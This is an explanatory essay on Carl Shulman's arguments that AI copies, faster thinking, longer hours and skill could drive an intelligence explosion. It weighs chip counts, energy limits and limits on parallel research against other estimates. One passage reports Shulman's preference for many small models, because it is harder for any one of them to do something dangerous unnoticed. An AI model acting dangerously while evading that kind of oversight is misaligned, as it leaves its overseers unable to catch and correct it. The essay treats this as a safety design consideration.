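# Carl Shulman's arguments on AI thinking speed, AI labor and the intelligence explosion

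## What Shulman claims and where the argument came from

Carl Shulman researches the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the risk of global catastrophes. He argues that AI research will speed up sharply once AI can do the work of human researchers, because computers will then supply the labor. Whoever owns the computers can run many copies of such an AI, each thinking faster than a human. The copies work on improving AI, and the improved AI supplies more labor. If each round of improvement comes faster than the one before, the result is an intelligence explosion.

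Shulman has made most of this argument only in conversation. He laid it out in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it in two parts in June 2023. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel introduced him as a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Shulman extended the argument to the whole economy in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. That interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, described him as an independent researcher with a blog called Reflective Disequilibrium.

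His papers include two with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on digital minds and their place in society, and one with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong that models a race between AI developers. The work closest to the interviews dates from about ten years earlier, when he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and used mainly Intel's data to analyze how much research effort each improvement in computer chips had required. A later report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy developed Shulman's work into a model whose parameters anyone can change. But when Patel asked about his working life in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that listeners were hearing a backlog of ideas he had not yet published. He also called his views contrarian and said that almost nobody else studies these questions with detailed models of this kind. So a reader has to piece the argument together from spoken answers,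 which mix measured quantities with round numbers he chose to make a point.

The numbers for thinking speed are all of the second sort. Shulman gives no single estimate of how much faster than a human an AI would think. In the first part of the conversation, he imagines AIs that do the work of individual researchers at 10 or 100 times human speed. If there were about as many of these AIs as human researchers, and they worked at 100 times human speed, they would do a century of the human research community's work in a year.

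The figures of 1,000 and 1,000,000 come from the second part, which is about whether a society can stay stable for very long periods. If a war destroys civilization once every thousand years of subjective time (time measured by how much thinking a mind does), minds that think a thousand times as fast as humans would have one such war per calendar year. At a million times, they would have one roughly every nine hours. Any large number would have made the same point. Patel, the interviewer, adds his own example of a thousand years of intellectual progress in a week, which is about 52,000 times the human pace. That figure describes the progress of a whole civilization, not the speed of one mind.

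### Four sources of AI labor

Shulman argues from limits that humans have and an AI would not. He told Patel that he would not assume huge qualitative improvements, or that humans are far from the best possible software in most respects. But humans live too briefly to train for very long, and they cannot build other software into their brains, copy themselves, or run faster. On his account, an AI with human abilities and without these limits would already be wildly superintelligent. The explosion would begin well before that point, with weaker systems whose owners run them in enormous numbers.

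Patel asked whether he literally meant a million copies of a researcher working on the same problem, or whether the population was just a way of thinking about it. Shulman answered that the literal picture is a lower bound, and that he often means something more like an "effective population": the number of people it would take to have the same effect. Effective labor, in that sense, is the amount of human work that would have the same effect as the AI work being done. It has four factors:

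effective labor = copies × speed ratio × hours relative to a human × skill relative to a human

The formula summarizes Shulman's reasoning. He did not write it down, and he never multiplies all four terms together in this form.

The copy count is the number of instances of an AI running at the same time. In Shulman's simplest case, a firm has an AI worker that can replace a human. If the firm doubles its computers, it can run two instances, which can do different jobs or work on different design problems. The speed ratio is how many times faster one copy completes a line of thought than a human doing the same work. Hours matter too, and Shulman says a machine that runs all 168 hours of the week has a fourfold advantage over a person, which fits a 40-hour job (168 ÷ 40 = 4.2). Skill covers everything that makes an hour of the AI's work worth more or less than an hour of a typical researcher's.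 Shulman points to training on far more text than anyone could read, steady focus, and familiarity with tools too new for any human to have long experience with them. He often uses wages as the measure, since employers already pay the best people in a field many times what they pay the average person.

To use invented numbers, 1,000 copies that think at ten times human speed, work around the clock and have ordinary skill equal 1,000 × 10 × 4.2 × 1, or 42,000 human workers. If someone measures the speed ratio by output per week instead of output per working hour, it already includes the longer hours, and multiplying by 4.2 counts them twice. The formula also treats one copy at a hundred times human speed as equal to a hundred copies at human speed. That is about right for many separate tasks but wrong for a single chain of reasoning, because each step depends on the one before it and a hundred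 people can't do them all at once.

### One stock of chips

Running more copies and running them faster also use the same hardware. A given stock of chips can perform a limited number of operations per second, and each step of an AI's thinking uses some of them, so running a copy twice as fast takes at least twice the computing power and leaves less for the others. Chips that can run 1,000 copies at human speed could run at most 100 copies at ten times human speed, or 10 copies at a hundred times. Multiplying a copy count from one of Shulman's answers by a speed from another may therefore count the same chips twice.

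Shulman gave 80,000 Hours an example of how this works on real machines. AI developers train and run most large models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Shulman thinks that one H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about as many operations per second as a human brain but has less memory, so a single chip would have trouble storing a model the size of a brain. A thousand H100s together might have enough memory, and they would have about a thousand brains' worth of computing power to run that one model. He says they could run it thousands of times as often as a brain runs, though his own figures imply a number closer to one thousand. He notes that current systems use this surplus computing power to run the same model on many different pieces of data, which is a large copy count in the terms above. The example doesn't show that the same chips could string those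 runs together into one mind that thinks thousands of times as fast.

A developer can also use computing power to run a larger, more capable model. Shulman told Patel that it is generally more effective to use a bigger model and call on it less often, up to the point where the two approaches cost the same. He expects very large models to work as researchers and managers, and models a hundredth of the size to do easy tasks. But where humans do not yet trust their AIs, he would rather have many small models work separately on pieces of a problem, because it is harder for any one of them to do something dangerous unnoticed. He accepts that this would slow the work down.

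Hours is the only one of the four factors that requires little or nothing extra, because the chips can run all night anyway. The factor just corrects for comparing them with people, who stop working at the end of the day.

### Copying a worker at its best

The idea that software workers can multiply and speed up is much older than the interviews. Shulman (2010) applied it to emulations in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A whole brain emulation is a software model that reproduces a particular human brain's behavior closely enough to do the same work. Its makers would scan a brain and copy its workings, whereas developers of today's AI models train a new system on data. Shulman leaves open whether an emulation would have a mind, because the economic argument depends only on its behavior. He cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, whose estimates suggested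 that emulation might be feasible by mid-century.

Shulman wrote that emulations might soon outnumber humans and do almost any task more cheaply, since they could be "freely copied and run at increased speeds". That phrase includes the first two factors, copies and speed, but gives no number for either. The paper also follows the economist Robin Hanson in describing what would set the number of copies in a competitive market. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than it costs to rent the hardware, someone will make another copy, until wages fall to the price of the computing.

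The paper's most original argument about productivity, which covers the other two factors, is that an emulation could be kept working near its peak. Human output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops during sleep. The operators of an emulation could save its state at regular intervals and find the moment at which it worked best. For each short task, they would start a copy from that saved state, let it do the job, then delete it and give the computing power to a fresh copy for the next job. For a task that outlasts the peak, they would let the emulation learn what it needed, save it again, and split the remaining work into short pieces for copies made from the new state.

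Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour. If a worker gets three times as much done in its best hour as in an average one, the same hardware yields three times the work, with no more copies running at once and none of them thinking faster. This requires deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, which most people would not accept for themselves. The superorganisms of the title are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves in this way for shared aims, and who could therefore outcompete emulations that are not.

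Shulman called this gain a one-time multiplier and expected more from a second method. Experimenters could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. The workers themselves improve with each round, so this method is closer to the feedback loop in the later interviews.

The severalfold gain depends on the difference between a fresh human and a tired one, so it is no guide to present AI systems, which do not tire. The practice of starting and discarding copies has carried over completely, and Shulman remarked to Patel that AIs "are constantly spawned and deleted on the servers". The advantage in education has carried over too. A human child has to learn everything from the beginning, while a new GPU can run an AI as capable as any other as soon as someone has copied the file. As for emulation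 itself, Shulman said in 2023 that in the 2000s he had regarded neuroscience as a backstop, in case AI researchers found it absurdly difficult to discover the right algorithms. They made progress without it. The argument about labor still applies because it requires only that the worker be software.

### The spare-hardware argument

In October 2010 Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk in Munich on how much hardware will be available when the first human-level AI runs, a question that the emulation paper had not addressed. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from a familiar forecast that computers will cheaply exceed the processing power of the brain within a few decades, that the software will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The weak step is the one about software, because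 people could have fast enough computers and still not know how to write an AI. If software progress depends on rare insights and slow experiments, the AI could come long after the hardware it needs.

The delay affects how fast the explosion can grow. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg reasons that the effective intelligence of an AI is proportional to the hardware its owners can give it, which they can use to run it faster, make it more capable, or run more copies. These are three of the four factors, and they already share one stock of chips. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will probably need about as much computing power as any project can afford. Little will be left for additional copies, so at the start the explosion can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

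If the software comes late, hardware will have kept improving, and a project that could once have run only one AI will be able to run many. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every two years, a twenty-year delay means ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. The builders could immediately run 1,000 copies at human speed, 100 copies at ten times human speed if the software allowed it, or a much larger model. An explosion that begins this way can be sudden. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late and very sharp explosion, and Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late and smooth one. He added that a sharp explosion is more dangerous because it leaves societies little time to prepare and tempts whoever is ahead to neglect safety.

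Sandberg himself described the argument as general and "maybe not too deep". Its logic is valid, but the early case assumes that building the first human-level AI takes about as much hardware as running it, an assumption that no longer looks right. Developers now make AI by training, which for a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy for a day, and the chips remain available afterwards. In his 2023 version, Shulman expects the hardware behind a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars to be enough for tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds. On that view, there is a large hardware surplus even if the software arrives early, and the size of the first AI workforce depends on how many copies the training hardware can run.

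## How he turns chips into a number of workers

### Forty workers per chip

Shulman estimates the size of the AI workforce from chip production. He told Patel in 2023 that existing factories make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. He then supposed that each GPU runs software that is as efficient as a human mind, learns from as little data as a person needs and has no major weaknesses. Such an AI would also work 168 hours a week, draw on wide reading and stay focused. He concluded that each GPU would do the work of 40 existing workers, perhaps more, and that the workforce would grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

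The multiplication holds at the bottom of his range, where ten million GPUs at 40 workers each make 400 million workers and twenty million make 800 million. The total passes a billion above 25 million GPUs.

His count of chips was high for 2023. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, put the world's entire stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 10 million H100s about two years later. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, to roughly 100 million by the end of 2027. At that rate factories would add about 12 million H100 equivalents in 2025, 28 million in 2026 and more than 60 million in 2027, so Shulman's figure fits the present better than it fit 2023. He may have been thinking of what the factories could make. Nvidia had accounted for less than a tenth of the 2021 revenue of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and he thought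 that redirecting existing factories could raise the output of AI chips more than tenfold.

The 40 splits into two parts:

4.2 (hours) × about 9.5 (skill, focus and education) = 40 workers per chip

Most of the uncertainty lies in the other factor, since the hours are simple arithmetic. Shulman gave Patel no derivation for it, but pointed out that nobody has a thousand years of experience with TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, and that companies would pay such a person millions of dollars a year. In 2024 he gave 80,000 Hours something closer to a derivation. He said that wages double and then quadruple as people go from some high school to a university degree and then a graduate degree. He finds it plausible that a million years of education would raise wages to 4, 8 or 16 times those of a typical graduate-degree holder, though he does not expect a 10,000-fold increase.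 Combined with the longer hours, those multiples give 17, 34 or 67 workers per chip, so 40 is well within the range.

He uses a different baseline in each interview. In 2023 he compared the AI with people who already work on AI and chips, some of whom earn far more than a typical graduate. He says new researchers at OpenAI make over $1,000 an hour. An AI worth ten typical graduates might be worth only one or two of these researchers.

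Shulman treats a chip as having about one brain's worth of computing power, enough to run one mind at human speed. His calculation uses no speed ratio. Pooling chips to run fewer, faster minds would not add to the total.

The figure applies to a late stage of the intelligence explosion. Shulman expects that early on, developers will have to call on weaker AIs thousands of times to match one human worker.

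### What a chip could earn

Shulman also does the calculation in dollars. In 2024 he priced an H100 at about $30,000 and skilled professional work at $100 an hour. A chip that did as much of this work per hour as one professional would earn back its price in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running.

The 2023 version used a much higher wage. The best software engineers earn millions of dollars a year, so a chip that matched them and worked four times as long might bring in close to $10 million. At about $1,140 an hour, it would repay the same $30,000 in just over a day. The elevenfold gap between the two wages is the same skill factor, expressed in dollars.

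Chips would cost more if manufacturers tried to expand very quickly. Shulman noted that TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If its customers had to pay for all that equipment within one year, its prices would have to more than double. He thinks buyers could easily afford this, and he told Patel that they could pay ten times as much. At $300,000, a chip earning $100 an hour would pay for itself in 3,000 hours, or about four months.

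The wage is the weaker assumption. Employers pay $100 an hour because skilled people are scarce, and hundreds of millions of new workers would end the scarcity. Shulman accepts this, and expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to fall at least ten-thousandfold relative to the price of a piece of toast. The 300-hour figure is therefore a reason for companies to rush to buy the first chips that can do this work, but it can't be used to estimate what the hundred-millionth chip would earn.

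### Fifty thousand brains per person

In another calculation from 2024, Shulman estimates how much thinking the Earth's energy supply could support, regardless of the number of chips. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times what humanity uses. He supposes that people capture 5% or 10% of it, which he rounds to a million watts for each person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person.

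Shulman values this labor at $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. One brain equivalent then produces $876,000 worth of work a year, and 50,000 produce $43.8 billion. He rounds these figures up to nearly a million dollars and more than $50 billion. The higher total still holds because the 50,000 is rounded down. Five percent of the sunlight, divided among eight billion people, is 1.25 million watts each, enough for 62,500 brain equivalents and about $55 billion of work a year.

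He adds that the budget of a million watts per person could sustain 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each. They would use all of it, so a person could have the full number of brains, the full number of robots, or a mix with fewer of each.

This is an upper limit for a mature technology, so it is little help in estimating the workforce in the first years of an intelligence explosion. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, 35 times what a brain uses. A million watts would run about 1,400 H100s, and giving everyone on Earth that many would take about 11 trillion chips. For a long time, the number of chips would limit the workforce much more than sunlight would.

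### Whether a chip can stand in for a brain

In his 2023 calculation, Shulman counts one H100 as one brain. He relies on a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about what an H100 performs at the numerical precision usual in AI. Nobody has measured the brain's rate, so researchers infer it from what neurons and their connections do, and their estimates differ by several powers of ten.

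Even if a brain needed a hundred times as much computing power as an H100 supplies, Shulman's 400 million workers would shrink only to 4 million, which is still about a hundred times the tens of thousands he started from.

Efficient software is a much stronger assumption, because a chip that performs the right number of operations is useless without a program that turns them into good work. Shulman said in 2024 that AI systems had recently matched earlier results in image recognition and language with a hundredth of the computation, but still had a long way to go to match the brain.

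Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, came to a different view of that efficiency. They estimated how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) OpenAI's computers could produce in a day, and divided by the number a human worker gets through in a day. The answer was tens of millions of workers. They then tried the brain method. OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and at 10¹⁵ a second for each brain that comes to only about 100,000 workers, which Epoch AI, the research group that published the article, describes as around 500 times fewer. (The article also mentions 7 million workers, which would make the ratio about 70.)

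On either ratio, the models of 2025 produced text with far less computation than the brain comparison implies, but only for a narrow set of tasks. The article noted that humans could do many things that AI systems could not do with any amount of computing. The models lacked range, so Shulman's argument depended more on AI having no major weaknesses than on its efficiency.

Shulman himself raised memory as a limit. Copies that run together can reduce the problem by sharing one stored model, but each copy also needs working memory for its own task. The forecast AI 2027 bases its estimate of the number of research agents on how fast chips can read their memory, because an estimate based on operation counts would be misleading.

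An October 2026 report by Jason Li, summarized on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, uses the supply of fast memory built into AI chips to estimate how many AI agents could run at once. Li estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, the most capable available, or billions using efficient open models. Dividing the frontier range by the forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 gives between a third of an agent and almost two agents per chip. This ratio is rough because the two forecasts use different methods and may not cover the same chips, but it is based on existing models and is close to Shulman's one mind per chip.

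### Copies that are not geniuses

Patel doubted that numbers could make up for talent. He said that when a million people work on a problem, hundreds of them are super geniuses and thousands more are very smart. A million copies of one AI would all have the same ability, and if that fell short of genius, together they might not achieve much.

Shulman first replied by pointing to solar power and the Human Genome Project, where more effort had kept producing results over a wide range. He saw no reason why the returns should suddenly collapse at today's level. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because those fields grew by adding people with the full spread of human talent. He then argued that if AIs can do the work of the individual researchers, they can do what the research community does, and a skeptic has to explain which part of the work they cannot do. This argument is sound, but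 it assumes an AI that already matches the best researchers as well as the average ones.

He relied more on his idea of an "effective population", in which developers can trade quantity for quality. In board games, a program can reach the same strength with a bigger network or with more calls to a smaller one. Weaker language models can likewise take a majority vote over many answers, or search through possibilities as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, did.

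These methods have limits that are relevant to Patel's worry. A vote corrects random slips but not a mistake that every copy makes, and identical copies will share many mistakes. Search works well in Go because the rules determine who has won. A program can also check whether code passes its tests, but no such check exists for whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years.

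Patel then strengthened the objection by suggesting that an AI might contribute almost nothing to research until it approaches the level of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. He observed that OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street could hire mediocre people to free up the time of their best ones, but don't. Shulman agreed that such thresholds exist. For example, a driverless car with ten times the human accident rate is worthless because the insurance would cost more than the driver's wages it saves. He gave such thresholds as a reason why "we're not there yet", and expected them to matter less as AI systems became more reliable.

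He also accepted that some researchers contribute more than ten times as much as the average employee. But AI companies need a lot of engineering and small-scale experiments as well as big ideas, and AIs can do useful work in quantities that no one would hire people to do, such as writing a billion programming exercises to train the next model. The more the work of top researchers limits progress, he said, the more of the gains will come late, when AI can do everything.

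The dispute is about the skill factor in the estimate of 40. Copies of an AI as good as the best researchers might be worth 40 workers per chip. Copies of an AI as good as an average one would be worth about 4, only because they work longer hours. Copies below the threshold could be worth nearly nothing, however many there are.

Even good copies use chips that could otherwise run the experiments they propose. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are what limits research, a company should run no digital researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best humans. That conclusion is too strong wherever AI can also write the code, improve the design of an experiment or find a version that needs less compute. But experiments still need some of the chips, so an estimate of the number of AI researchers shouldn't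 assume that every chip in the world is running one.

### How many copies chips can run now

The essay *Counting AGIs* sets out five methods for estimating the size of the first population of human-level AIs, including brain equivalence. Others start with the cost of running a model or the hardware that trained it. The results are hard to compare because each method uses a different definition of a worker.

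The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the number of AI workers worldwide in early 2026 at only 6.8 million. One of its three methods calculates how many workers could be paid for with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay the major AI providers. The post assumes that each worker works 40 hours a week and writes 100 tokens a second while working, or about 57.6 million a month. At those hours, 6.8 million workers equal only about 1.6 million copies running around the clock. Li's 33 to 171 million agents all run at the same time, so even the low end of Li's range is about 20 times the post's estimate, rather than the five times that the raw numbers suggest. Part of the gap may arise because Li includes hardware due to ship through 2027.

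Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman reported for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from training hardware, as Shulman did when he spoke of tens or hundreds of millions of minds. It estimates that the computing power used to train an early-2025 frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years if developers used efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones. If each copy matched a top researcher, the total would equal millions of top researchers. The estimate is not a fully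 independent check on Shulman's, because Davidson's earlier model grew out of Shulman's work.

Forethought also describes how that could fail. The first AI able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. At Shulman's rate of 40 workers per copy, the same number would do the work of 400 million people. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 100,000 because they assume different amounts of work per copy.

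Eth and Davidson expect the gap to narrow after the first such systems appear, because software needs less and less computing power to run. They estimate that its efficiency doubles about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take about five years, or less if the AIs sped up the research.

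## Faster minds compared with more minds

When each step of the research depends on the one before, a hundred AIs at human speed can't replace one AI at a hundred times human speed. Some people conclude that time matters more than the number of workers. Shulman responds that AIs could do a century of research in a year.

### A century of research in a year

Patel had asked whether economic models based on the number of human researchers apply to AIs. Shulman told Patel that more computing power lets AIs do more tasks at once. He then raised the intuition that progress depends on how much time passes, and not on how many people are working on a problem at a given point. He thinks this "doesn't bear out super well". But AIs can also run faster, so he has an argument that works even if the intuition is right. It has four premises:

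1. Given 100 years, the human research community could solve a certain set of algorithm problems, such as inventing the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.
2. AIs can do the work of the individual human researchers.
3. The effective population of these AIs is about the same as the human one.
4. Each AI runs 100 times as fast as a human.

The AIs could therefore solve the same problems in one year. Unlike the estimate of 40 workers per chip, this argument depends on a speed ratio, but it doesn't require an assumption about how well research divides among extra people. This is because ten thousand AIs would go through the same discussions and dead ends as ten thousand humans in less time.

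Shulman says that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny the second premise by explaining why the AIs can't really do the same things as the humans. But someone could accept that premise and still reject the conclusion, because the conclusion also requires everything that the researchers wait for to run 100 times as fast. A month-long training run still takes a month when the researchers think faster, and to them the wait lasts more than eight years.

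### Whether time matters more than headcount

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in detail for the importance of time in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He described time as the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented jet planes at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. He thought science scales very badly with the number of scientists, because there were far more of them after 1970 than before but he saw no matching increase in real progress, though he admitted he knew most fields only from a distance.

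He also pointed out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, although it could have afforded to. In a comment on a draft, Shulman said that Intel might rationally wait because it expects to build on discoveries made elsewhere. If so, Intel's hiring is weak evidence about what would happen if the whole field doubled its research staff.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky says that the team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov still won. More minds helped, though nowhere near in proportion to their number. Kasparov was apparently reading the team's online discussions, which makes the result less informative.

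Yudkowsky blamed much of the poor scaling on human institutions and slow speech, which he noted need not limit AIs. So even if he is right about human science, AI copies might scale better than people do.

However, Shulman has historical evidence that the number of minds matters. Earlier in the conversation with Patel, he cited an old paper, which he believed was by the economist Michael Kremer, on technological growth in regions that had little contact with one another. Over the same span of time, progress seems to have been faster where the connected population was larger. Eurasia had the largest, while Tasmania had so few people that it lost some of its fishing techniques. The gap may be partly explained by differences in climate, crops and animals, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that headcount hardly matters.

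Shulman's position in 2023 seems to reverse the one he took in a 2010 talk with Sandberg. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg wrote that the two of them had suggested AI software depends on rare insights and slow experiments, which are serial bottlenecks that extra researchers do little to speed up. He wrote that 10,000 people working for a year likely cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten years.

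Both groups put in 10,000 years of work, so the comparison implies only that ten times as many people make progress less than ten times as fast. Someone can accept that and still think headcount matters a great deal. The talk also presented the bottleneck as a hypothesis, and the wording is Sandberg's. Shulman may have become more optimistic about adding researchers, but the two statements don't contradict each other.

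### The same chips used in two ways

The loss from adding researchers is called the parallelization penalty. A simple way to include it is to raise the number of copies to a power below one:

pace of research = copies^0.5 × speed ratio

With an exponent of 0.5, chosen only as an illustration, four times as many copies double the pace of progress. Thinking four times as fast quadruples it, because the same group goes through the same steps sooner. In the 2010 comparison, 10,000 people would make 100 units of progress in one year, while 1,000 people would make about 32 units a year and 316 in ten years.

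Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies at human speed. Their research pace is the square root of a million, or 1,000. The same chips could at best run 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. The pace would then be 100 times the square root of 10,000, or 10,000, which is ten times as fast.

This advantage depends heavily on the exponent. At 0.8 it falls to about 2.5, and at 1, where research can be divided perfectly among researchers, it disappears. At 0.3 it rises to about 25.

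Another reason to prefer fewer, faster copies is that they need less communication with one another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still requires, draws on Brooks's law from software engineering, which it takes to mean that the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs of members, and a group of a million has about 500 billion. With good management, most pairs never need to talk, but somebody has to design and run it.

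The example assumes that a copy running 100 times as fast needs only 100 times the computing power. Customers already pay extra for speed. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). At that price, a fixed budget buys a sixth as many copies, so with an exponent of 0.5 the fast version has to be about 2.4 times as fast to be worth buying. Prices include profit, though, and may not reflect how much computing power the faster version uses.

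### Work that cannot be hurried

So far the pace of research has depended only on thinking. Suppose instead that researchers spend 80% of a project thinking and 20% waiting for experiments that take the same time however fast anyone thinks. If they think 100 times as fast, the project takes

0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.20 = 0.208

of the original time, which makes it about 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times as fast. Under this assumption, Shulman's century of research takes nearly 21 years instead of one.

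This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe how much computers gain from working in parallel. The law limits the gains from extra copies more strictly than the gains from extra speed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, including some in physics and sequential decision-making, are inherently serial, meaning they require long chains of steps that parallel computing can't get around. A faster mind gets through such a chain sooner, but adding more minds doesn't speed it up.

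Waiting for experiments also narrows the gap between the two uses of the chips. If a company running 10,000 copies at human speed gets a hundred times as many chips, and the exponent is 0.5, adding copies makes the thinking ten times as fast, while speeding up the existing copies makes it 100 times as fast. But if a fifth of the original time goes to experiments that neither can shorten, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times as fast with more copies and 4.8 times as fast with faster ones. Speeding up the copies then makes the project only about a third faster than adding copies does, compared with ten times as fast for the thinking alone.

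The share of time spent waiting differs from field to field. Yudkowsky contrasted mathematics, where thinking speed is almost the only limit, with astronomy, where faster thinkers would still have to wait for telescope time. He noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited by their researchers and not by their instruments. By that test, AI research is partly like astronomy, because companies keep their expensive chips running all night. According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI can speed up a field depends on three things: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

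Researchers can also change the share. When Patel raised the problem of costly training runs, Shulman answered that AIs would learn more from small networks and from short problems in mathematics and programming. Researchers who have a hundred times as long to think between results could also plan better experiments and need fewer of them. The 4.8-fold gain is therefore a result of holding the experiments fixed, and real researchers would try hard not to. (A shortage of computing power for experiments is a separate limit, which could slow research even if each experiment were quick.)

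### Epoch AI's ceiling on parallel research

The formula with the exponent unrealistically allows any pace, given enough copies. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models share this flaw. A manufacturer who doubles all the inputs to a factory can make twice as many goods, but two research teams might write the same paper, and the second copy would be worth almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

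He therefore adds a new quantity, parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets people or AIs divide research, coordinate it and put the results together:

effective research input = the smaller of the research input available and the amount that parallelization technology can use

If a company's tools could coordinate only 100,000 AI researchers, running a million would achieve no more than running 100,000 until the tools improved. Trammell's example of such a tool is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

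How quickly this technology improves determines what happens after AI takes over research. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion are unaffected. If it falls behind but still improves faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

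One cause of the ceiling is what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment. This limits fast minds as well as numerous ones, and it is why the 20% in the example above is fixed.

The other cause is coordination, which mainly limits the number of copies. AIs should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records without years of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may later find ways to make their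 AIs more varied.

Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly despite these limits, and he doesn't conclude that they will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He thinks the height of the ceiling is important and that hardly anyone has studied it. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. At some size, most of the extra agents would duplicate each other's work. If experimenters also tried smaller groups of faster agents on the same chips, they could measure the exponent that was assumed in the example above.

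### A million workers, then four billion

Ryan Greenblatt estimates both the speed and the number of AI copies in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a post he calls more speculative than usual. He guesses that when AI fully automates AI research, a company will be able to run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Together they would equal a million such researchers.

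His median estimate is that better software then multiplies effective compute by a million in the first year, if the company goes as fast as possible. He supposes that each tenfold increase triples the number of copies and makes each 1.25 times as fast, with the rest of the gain making them smarter. Six such increases multiply the number of copies by roughly 1,000 and their speed by roughly four. That gives 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equal to four billion workers before counting their greater ability. If there were 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed to start with, the same multipliers would give 30 million at 120 times.

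Total labor grows 4,000-fold in this illustration. With the exponent of 0.5, research would speed up only about 126-fold, because most of the added labor comes from more copies. This estimate leaves out the gain in ability, which Greenblatt thinks would take the AIs well beyond the best humans.

The 50 in his example also combines speed with other advantages. He multiplies a factor of 3 for working all hours without getting tired, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to a cheaper, faster model when the work allows, then rounds the resulting 60 down. His factor of 3 replaces Shulman's 4.2 for longer hours. Of the four factors, direct speed is the closest to something people measure on existing models.

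### How fast models run now

A model's speed is usually measured in tokens per second. The developer Martin Alderson remembers when the best models ran at 30 to 60, and writes that this has changed faster than he expected. He says in *speed vs intelligence* that at about 100 tokens per second, text arrives as fast as he can skim it. Willison reported in February 2026 that OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second for a new model. He had already demonstrated Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, running at 2,000 per second on Cerebras chips in October 2024.

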